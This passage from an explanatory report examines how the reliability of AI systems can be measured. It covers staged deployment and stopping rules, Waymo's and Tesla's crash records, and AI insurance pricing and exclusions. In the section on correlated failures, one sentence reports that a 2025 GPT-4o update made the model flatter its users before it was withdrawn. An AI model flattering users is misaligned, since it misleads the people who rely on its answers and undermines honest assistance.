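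The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the office or the company end the pilot at any time and for any reason. It also requires monthly counts of accepted and refused requests, so the state knows how much the system is being used. The federal Food and Drug Administration might also have authority, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

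### Releasing general-purpose models in stages

A general-purpose model is harder to release in this way, because its developer can't list all the tasks people will give it. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

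OpenAI used the intervals between releases to look for misuse and to work with outside researchers. Its November announcement, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, reported that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. A program for detecting the full model's text was right about 95% of the time. By then, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

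These measurements helped OpenAI judge the next step, since the full model appeared only slightly more convincing than the version already in circulation. The lack of evidence of misuse was less informative, because spammers don't disclose which software they use. OpenAI hadn't published what credibility score or number of abuses would have stopped the release. It could pause between stages, but it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded or stop others from building one. Two graduate students released their own version of the full model in August.

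Anthropic now divides access by user. In November 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Keeping the less restricted product away from most people limits harm. Unlike GPT-2, both run on a service the company can withdraw.

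The arrangement is less useful as a staged experiment. Suppose 100 approved laboratories use Mythos for a year without misusing it. That would be good evidence about approved laboratories but weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could use it, because Anthropic chose those users for being less likely to cause harm. Trouble-free use of Fable doesn't settle the question either, since its safeguards may have prevented misuse. Before relaxing them, Anthropic would need to know how many dangerous requests they blocked, how many they missed, and how many harmless requests they blocked. Anthropic also decides for itself whether to widen access, although one bill in Congress would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

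### Users run stages of their own

Once a company releases an agent, its customers decide how much freedom to give it. A user may at first approve each change a coding agent proposes, and later let it work alone for an hour. Anthropic measured this among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

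Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible division of labour, especially if they have learned which tasks the agent handles badly.

But these figures don't show that the extra freedom was safe. People who had bad experiences may have quit before their 750th session, so the users who remained were more satisfied. Experienced users may also give the agent different work. And someone who has approved 500 changes has evidence only about how the agent works under supervision. If they corrected ten serious mistakes along the way, those mistakes would have gone uncorrected had the agent been working alone.

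Few users write down in advance how many mistakes would lead them to restrict an agent again. A company could set this limit for them, for instance by requiring approval again after an agent deletes the wrong file. It could also check a random sample of the work done without approval, so that the record doesn't consist only of errors somebody happened to notice.

### When stages become a schedule

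Staged deployment loses most of its value as evidence if the next stage will go ahead whatever the results. There is pressure to proceed anyway, because customers are waiting, officials have announced the programme, and each stage without a disaster makes the next one feel safer. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, has warned about a related danger, "scope creep". TechTarget explains that a supplier may later make significant changes to an accepted AI system with much less scrutiny than the original received.

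Utah's officials promise that pilots will advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and their conduct partly supports this. Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after it began, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list of medicines the system may renew. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, with the office's approval. That averages little more than one prescription for each of about 190 medicines, and successful renewals of allergy tablets would have helped blood thinners advance too. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

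Even so, the figure of 250 prescriptions measures how much the system was used, not how well it performed. Doctronic's original agreement named the rates it would measure, including agreement between the AI system and physicians, but set no minimum for any of them, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether 91% counted as a pass. It would clearly have failed under Legion's rule. The amount of physician review in the second stage is also uncertain. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

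A useful stopping rule would specify which outcomes count, how many cases to test, what result the system needs to advance, which events send it back a stage, and who decides. It would also have to limit repeated attempts. Over ten batches of 100 cases, the system with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 45% chance of passing the 95% test at least once, and a reader who saw only the successful batch would think the test had worked.

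Publishing the rule beforehand would let outsiders see any changes to it and check whether the company and the state had followed it. Some changes will be justified, as the new requirement for each group of medicines was, but lowering a threshold just after a disappointing month would need an explanation.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. A strict limit can hold back a good system because of bad luck, and patients who can't see a doctor may suffer from the delay. A rule about agreement rates could also miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so officials need to keep the power to stop a pilot for reasons outside the rule. Letting a system advance after it has missed a published threshold is more dangerous, and should require a public explanation and the consent of someone with no stake in the launch.

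## What does the driverless-car record show?

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of any AI system. US regulators make companies report their crashes, and the largest operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles that way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have been.

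### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, 106 of them in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the system handed back control right before impact.

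An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the rules. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, recalls speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether. Companies now have to report the following:

| Event | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
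| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Slight damage after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

Before the reporting rules changed in mid-2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside entering a car park could trigger a report. A fall in reports since then therefore wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.

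The order has never required mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burdens. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. For similar reasons, it turned down requests to add near misses, and it left the order unchanged. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Mondaq reported in October 2025 that a proposal was due the next month, but in May 2026 the agency was still planning one.

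*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports alone to compare the mix of crash types across all companies that file them, including those that publish no mileage. The mix doesn't show whether a company's overall crash rate has changed, because a company that halved its rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as before.

The reports also contain errors. NHTSA says companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. The agency doesn't require outside verification, though it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

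### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of its crashes in the federal reports by its own mileage. It includes every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (per million miles) | Expected from human drivers (per million miles) | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 (0.67) | 1,024 (3.77) | 82% | 79–85% |
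| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 (0.29) | 437 (1.61) | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.01) | 58 (0.21) | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's total but no uncertainty in the human rate, so they are too narrow.

The evidence on injuries and airbag crashes is strong and has been stable. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 83% fewer airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024. The reduction in serious injuries is too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on three cases. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report. Three more serious cases would double Waymo's rate and cut the reduction to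 90%.

When Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, Waymo's cars. Waymo makes this point in reply to critics, who sometimes object that its mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. Once the human sample is large, making it a thousand times larger hardly changes the result. More human miles also wouldn't show how Waymo's cars cope with snow, which is rare in all five places.

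The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% range, 87% to 99%). The latest data show a similar reduction, with 15 such crashes compared with an expected 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. This makes sense because even a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

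These totals combine every software release since the service began. Waymo says that dividing them by release would leave too few crashes to compare, and its recent figures support this. Between Waymo's totals for March and June 2026, the fleet added about 51 million miles and 27 injury crashes. That is 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, but chance could easily produce the difference.

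### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo knows about nearly every crash its cars have, but people often don't report theirs. The company's researchers therefore adjust the human crash figures in several steps.

They start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. Then they weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive equally in both. Their average is four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is

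0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

The researchers also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

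Finally, Waymo's researchers correct for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. The researchers don't make this correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

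The count of minor injuries in Waymo's crashes may be slightly incomplete. Waymo says NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report every alleged injury. But by NHTSA's description of the amended rules, a company may not have to report a sore neck that needs no hospital visit if another car caused the injury and did less than $1,000 of damage.

However well the data are adjusted, the result also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, because it wants to know how its cars change the current level of danger. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because its traffic data are annual averages. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the similar reduction in crashes that set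 off an airbag.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers went through the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates and some events that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64, the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure.

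IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, while IIHS also included crashes that only damaged property. The gap matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the human drivers' injury crashes in Waymo's overall comparison and under a third of the miles. Applying both methods to the same outcome would show whether the benchmark explains the gap.

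IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo lists the IIHS chief research officer among its safety research partners. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because no other company publishes its driverless miles.

One company's record can't stand for all driverless cars. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), used mileage that companies had reported to California regulators to compare their crash rates with those of Uber and other ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, while the rate for Cruise, then its main rival, was well above it.

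### Fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have now driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of having no more than one death over Waymo's distance.

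The record therefore doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, and Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to test this. The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. Those results depend on how well the simulation predicts what everyone else would have done.

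### The Swiss Re claims study

Crash counts include collisions that Waymo did nothing to cause. A liability claim is a demand for payment for harm a driver allegedly caused someone else, so claims roughly measure the crashes a driver caused. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with more than 500,000 claims from human drivers over 200 billion miles, adjusting for the postcodes where Waymo drives.

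Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, reports nine property damage claims against Waymo, 88% fewer than expected, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than expected. Because there were so few claims, the ranges for these reductions are wide, roughly 78–95% for property damage and 72–99% for bodily injury.

The study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

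Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) presents the work as joint research by Waymo and Swiss Re, and several authors of an earlier claims study also wrote Waymo's crash papers. That earlier study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Claims are harder to overlook than minor crashes because someone is seeking payment, but they can take years to arrive and settle, and not every victim makes one. Waymo still describes the later, larger study as under peer review. In 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners that includes claims research for its expansion into Europe.

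### School buses and recalls

A car can drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded Waymo cars passing illegally about 20 times that autumn, including some passes after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. The school district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

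None of the Austin passes injured a child, so they would add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. They were near misses at most, and NHTSA doesn't collect data on near misses. The public knows how many there were because the school district had its own cameras. The passes also show how a low average crash rate can hide a specific fault. School buses are a tiny part of city traffic, so a car that handled them badly could still have an excellent overall record until it hit somebody.

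For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars may be back at work the same day. Waymo's earlier recalls dealt with other narrow faults:

- In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other.
- In June 2024 it recalled 672 after one drove into a utility pole.
- In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 because of collisions with gates and chains.

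Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian and regulators found that the company had withheld details of the crash.

The towed truck is a clear example of correlated failures. Both cars misjudged how it would move because they ran the same software. Sharing software also lets a company correct every car at once, but the correction doesn't always work, as the bus violations after Waymo's first update show.

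### Tesla's figures

Tesla's published crash rates measure the software and a human driver together. In November 2025, Tesla reported about one major collision per 5 million miles for its supervised driving software, compared with one per about 700,000 miles for the average American driver. The software is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. If drivers prevented nine crashes for every one that happened, the software alone would have crashed ten times as often.

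Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for location and road type, while Tesla compares its cars with the average American driver, who has an older car and drives on a different mix of roads. Newer cars avoid some crashes whoever is driving. We therefore can't tell from the sevenfold difference how much of the benefit comes from Tesla's software, though the software may still be safe and helpful.

Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025, is more like Waymo's. At first each car carried a Tesla employee who could stop it, so crashes from that period don't show how the cars would perform without supervision.

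Tesla has also withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes from the public version of the federal database, calling them confidential business information. Without them, an outsider often can't tell whether a robotaxi hit another car or was standing still when another car hit it. NHTSA limits what companies may keep confidential, but they have been able to withhold the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating within its permitted conditions.

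### Why general-purpose AI has no such record

The driverless-car record depends on several advantages that other AI systems mostly lack. A mile is an obvious unit of exposure, and any two miles driven in Phoenix are at least roughly comparable. A language model's tasks range from correcting a comma to deleting a database, so a failure rate per task means little until someone sorts the tasks by type and by what could go wrong.

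Crashes are also hard to miss because they cause damage and injuries, and the other driver has good reason to complain. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so researchers could build a benchmark, though it took years. Nobody has comparable records of how often doctors, clerks or programmers make each kind of mistake that an AI system might make in their place.

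Regulation also contributed to the record. NHTSA's order requires every company it names to report crashes above a fairly low threshold, whereas the reporting laws for frontier models cover only incidents much closer to catastrophe. But the order alone would not have produced any crash rates. Waymo made those possible by choosing to publish its mileage, along with the case numbers that let others repeat its calculations. It could stop publishing this data at any time, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to publish its own.

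AI developers and the businesses that use their models could copy some of this now for narrow, repeated tasks with checkable results, such as the online shop's refunds. It would be much harder for a general assistant, because its developer can count conversations but often can't tell which went wrong.

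## What can insurance reveal about AI reliability?

An insurer that covers AI failures loses money if it misjudges how often they happen or how much they cost. It knows how many customers it covers, and they have a reason to report losses, so claims can fill some of the gaps in incident databases. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers because it had data on both claims and miles driven. For most other AI products, insurers have few claims to study, and in 2026 many were preparing to stop covering the risk.

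### From claims to prices

An insurance price starts from frequency, the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Suppose that refund agents at many online shops cause two claims per 100,000 refunds, and that the average claim costs $5,000. A shop that handles 120,000 refunds a year can expect 2.4 claims, so its expected loss is

2.4 × $5,000 = $12,000.

The insurer adds a margin because the estimate may be wrong and some years will be worse than average. A 25% margin brings the figure to $15,000. If running costs and profit make up a quarter of the premium, the shop pays $15,000 ÷ 0.75 = $20,000.

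*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula of this kind for AI agents, with further adjustments for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. It recommends measuring exposure by how much a customer uses AI, such as the number of requests to the model, because revenue and company size are crude substitutes.

Someone who sees only the $20,000 premium can't calculate a failure rate from it. One claim of $120,000 every ten years would also give an expected loss of $12,000. An expected loss of only $6,000 would lead to the same premium if the insurer was unsure enough to add a 150% margin.

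### How many claims are enough?

A new group of customers seldom produces enough claims to set a price. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, therefore combine the group's own claims with wider experience:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate.

Z is the credibility of the group's own claims, a weight from 0 to 1. Under one common standard, the claims get full weight once their number has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. If claims arrive independently and n is the expected number, the standard deviation is about √n. A normal distribution has 90% of its values within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so

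1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05

n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

At two claims per 100,000 refunds, it would take about 54 million refunds to produce that many claims. With fewer claims, actuaries often use the square root of the fraction they have. For 40 claims the weight is

√(40 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.19.

Suppose those 40 claims came from a million refunds, a rate of four per 100,000, while wider experience suggests a rate of two. The combined estimate is 0.19 × 4 + 0.81 × 2, or about 2.4, so the price would rise by only a fifth even though the group claims at twice the usual rate. If the group's true rate were two per 100,000, the chance of 40 or more claims would be less than one in 10,000, so the group is almost certainly worse than average. The square-root rule keeps prices steady and doesn't test whether a group differs from the rest. Other credibility methods account for how much true rates vary between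 groups, and could give the same 40 claims far more weight.

The figure of 1,082 also applies only to the frequency of claims. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the average claim, an insurer needs about ten times as many claims to estimate the total cost as precisely. The calculation fails if one faulty update causes most of the claims, because they then provide little more evidence than a single event.

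Insurers of a new AI product may have no relevant wider experience to draw on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using similar human mistakes as a guide, since a chatbot that reproduces a protected text creates much the same legal liability as an employee who does. This comparison is reasonable for estimating the severity of losses but less so for their frequency, because the chatbot may make the mistake far more or far less often.

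### Inspections, fire tests and crash ratings

Insurers have covered new technologies before they had many claims to learn from, often by examining the equipment themselves. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An inspector who found a corroded plate could record the fault and demand a repair before the boiler exploded. The company, now owned by Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026.

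Electricity brought new fire hazards, and in 1894 property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products and certify those that passed. Insurers came to treat its mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and building codes later adopted many of its standards. Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings let buyers compare the safety of models before there were enough deaths to compare death rates. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and much of the improvement came from design changes that the ratings prompted.

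Insurance claims can show what to fix. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, the professional society of American anaesthetists started a project with insurers to learn from claim files how patients had been harmed. Insurers then cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts give the project much of the credit.

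Nuclear insurers had almost no past claims to work from, but their engineers inspected the plants. The insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' figure was roughly right. A premium can therefore contain good information about a new technology if the insurer has closely examined what it covers.

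### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Insurers often looked much less closely at computer security. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces cyber insurance from narrow policies in the late 1990s to an established product in the late 2010s. Insurers gradually excluded electronic losses from general policies and sold separate cover for them. Breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 then provided much of the claims data that insurers had lacked.

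Insurers learned from those claims what a breach costs, but they still had trouble finding out how well a particular customer protected itself. They relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often filled in wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. CSIS cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, who concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers more secure. Insurers may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Major insurers didn't set up a partnership to share data until 2021.

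*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more positive about recent years. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and some scan a customer's systems from outside in minutes. The paper also cites loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. The wider gap may mean that careful insurers prevented losses, but an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by choosing safer customers or charging more.

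An outside scan would reveal less about an AI agent. It might find an exposed server, but whether the refund agent can pay the same customer twice depends on its instructions, permissions and safeguards, which are inside the shop's systems.

### AI exclusions

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an AI failure by default. Insurers call this silent coverage, and in March 2026 it accounted for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers may record an agent's mistake as a cyber or professional negligence claim, which makes it hard to count the claims that AI caused.

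Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, issued three optional exclusion forms for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. In April, The Information reported that the regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so this figure doesn't measure how many policies do. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

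The wording of AI exclusions varies widely. One filing by the insurer W. R. Berkley excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under such wording a customer could lose cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover in cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies, sometimes by changing a definition, so a business with all four may find that none pays. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents too.

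### Specialist cover

A small number of companies sell insurance specifically for AI:

| Seller | Since | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | A model performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate |
| AXA XL | October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act, for companies with their own generative AI projects |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability when a model underperforms, invents facts or breaks regulations |
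| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability for failures of AI agents, tied to an audit |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI |

Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. That could be enough for an online shop but not for a leading AI developer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

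*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. AIUC's public descriptions covered 44 of the threats, and Munich Re's covered only 12. The comparison relies on what insurers say in public, so a contract may pay for less. Munich Re's narrower product is probably the better source of evidence about reliability, because the insurer and the customer have to agree on a measurable performance standard before the policy starts. A buyer who could see that standard and the premium would learn a lot about the model.

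### What AIUC's standard tests

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines its insurance with a standard called AIUC-1. AIUC's founding team includes Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR, according to Fortune (2025). The standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents in business use. To be certified, a company must have specified safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in tests by outside evaluators. Every quarter, the evaluators repeat the tests and AIUC revises the standard.

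*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which discloses that its lead author works for AIUC, compares how AIUC-1 and older standards treat invented facts. AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and the agent must then pass a test. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends ways to measure and reduce invented facts. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention them, and requires companies only to define and document how they check their systems.

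Insurers can use tests to assess an AI agent before they have enough claims data. Tests under normal conditions estimate how often the agent fails, and deliberate attacks, known as red teaming, show how much damage it could do. To show with 95% confidence that a refund agent makes fewer than two costly mistakes per 100,000 refunds, evaluators would need about 150,000 realistic test cases with no costly mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* holds that red teaming can set an upper limit on the damage. Red teaming can't do so by itself, because a successful attack proves only that a loss of a certain size is possible, and a cleverer attacker might succeed where the testers failed.

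AIUC also has mixed incentives. A lenient standard would bring in more customers, but heavy claims would drive away its backers. Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a company that sells policies for which other insurers provide the capital. How much a bad decision hurts AIUC therefore depends on its share of the losses.

### Can insurers cover AI at all?

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner published criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied nine of them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. They judged that generative AI fails three: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too high, and customers know much more about their AI systems than insurers can verify. The other six criteria cover the randomness and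 frequency of losses, premiums, coverage limits, public policy and the law.

CSIS lists these three correctly in one place but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency. This matters because Jia and colleagues expect that, in the medium term, losses will become frequent enough for pricing. In their view, more claims would help with frequency, but the problems of size and verification could remain. They also call their ratings subjective and open to debate.

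To show how widely AI losses vary, CSIS lists an award of 812 Canadian dollars over an airline chatbot's false answer, a $25 million deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, but criminals committed the fraud, and the settlement was about copyright. An insurer would put these cases in separate classes, and losses within each class may vary much less.

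The Geneva Association's report also contains a table, adapted from the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 83 are excluded, 19 have limited cover and 10 have full cover. CSIS incorrectly counts 90 exclusions. All 83 come with a note that a customer may be able to buy a special extension. Many of the exclusions have little to do with AI. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't normally cover patent infringement, whether a person or an AI caused it.

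Information asymmetry can also skew claims data. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business insurance buyers, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures wanted cover more than others did. If those companies are also the ones that buy it, their claims will make AI look less reliable than it is for the average user. An insurer that accepts only the most careful applicants will get the opposite result.

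### One flaw, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss from its refund agent. The insurer can expect 100 claims a year, costing $5 million. If the shops fail independently, the number of claims will stay between about 80 and 120 in most years, and the insurer can plan for that.

Now suppose that all the agents run on one model, and the 1% is the chance that an update makes every agent misread the date of purchase and refund orders that are years old. The expected cost is still $5 million a year, but 99 years out of 100 have no claims, and the remaining year has 10,000, costing $500 million. An insurer that charged twice the expected cost and saved all of it would have only $100 million after ten years without claims.

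Insurers would get little warning from the claims record, because there is a 90% chance of ten straight years without a claim. Adding customers doesn't solve this problem if they all depend on the same model, because their failures would be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The real market lies between these two cases. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it about a week later. But each supplier offers several models, and many application developers keep a rival's model as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when it keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

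Insurers limit this danger by capping payments and excluding losses that start with the model's supplier. To enforce such an exclusion, a claims investigator must determine whether the model or the shop's own instructions caused the error, which may be impossible without good logs. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers insurers themselves against a single AI failure that affects many of their customers at once.

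### Reading a premium or an exclusion

If the insurer doubles the premium for refund agents, it may have measured more failures, or it may be less sure of its estimate, expect courts to award more, or face less competition. A discount for adding a particular safeguard is better evidence of measured risk. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' findings, and cyber insurers have given discounts of up to 25% for good security.

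Much of the AI insurance market still relies on opinion. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it acknowledged that most answers reflected views "rather than data". The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers were not modelling or pricing AI risk at all. When one of these insurers excludes AI, it is declining to guess at the risk, so the exclusion isn't evidence that AI products fail often.

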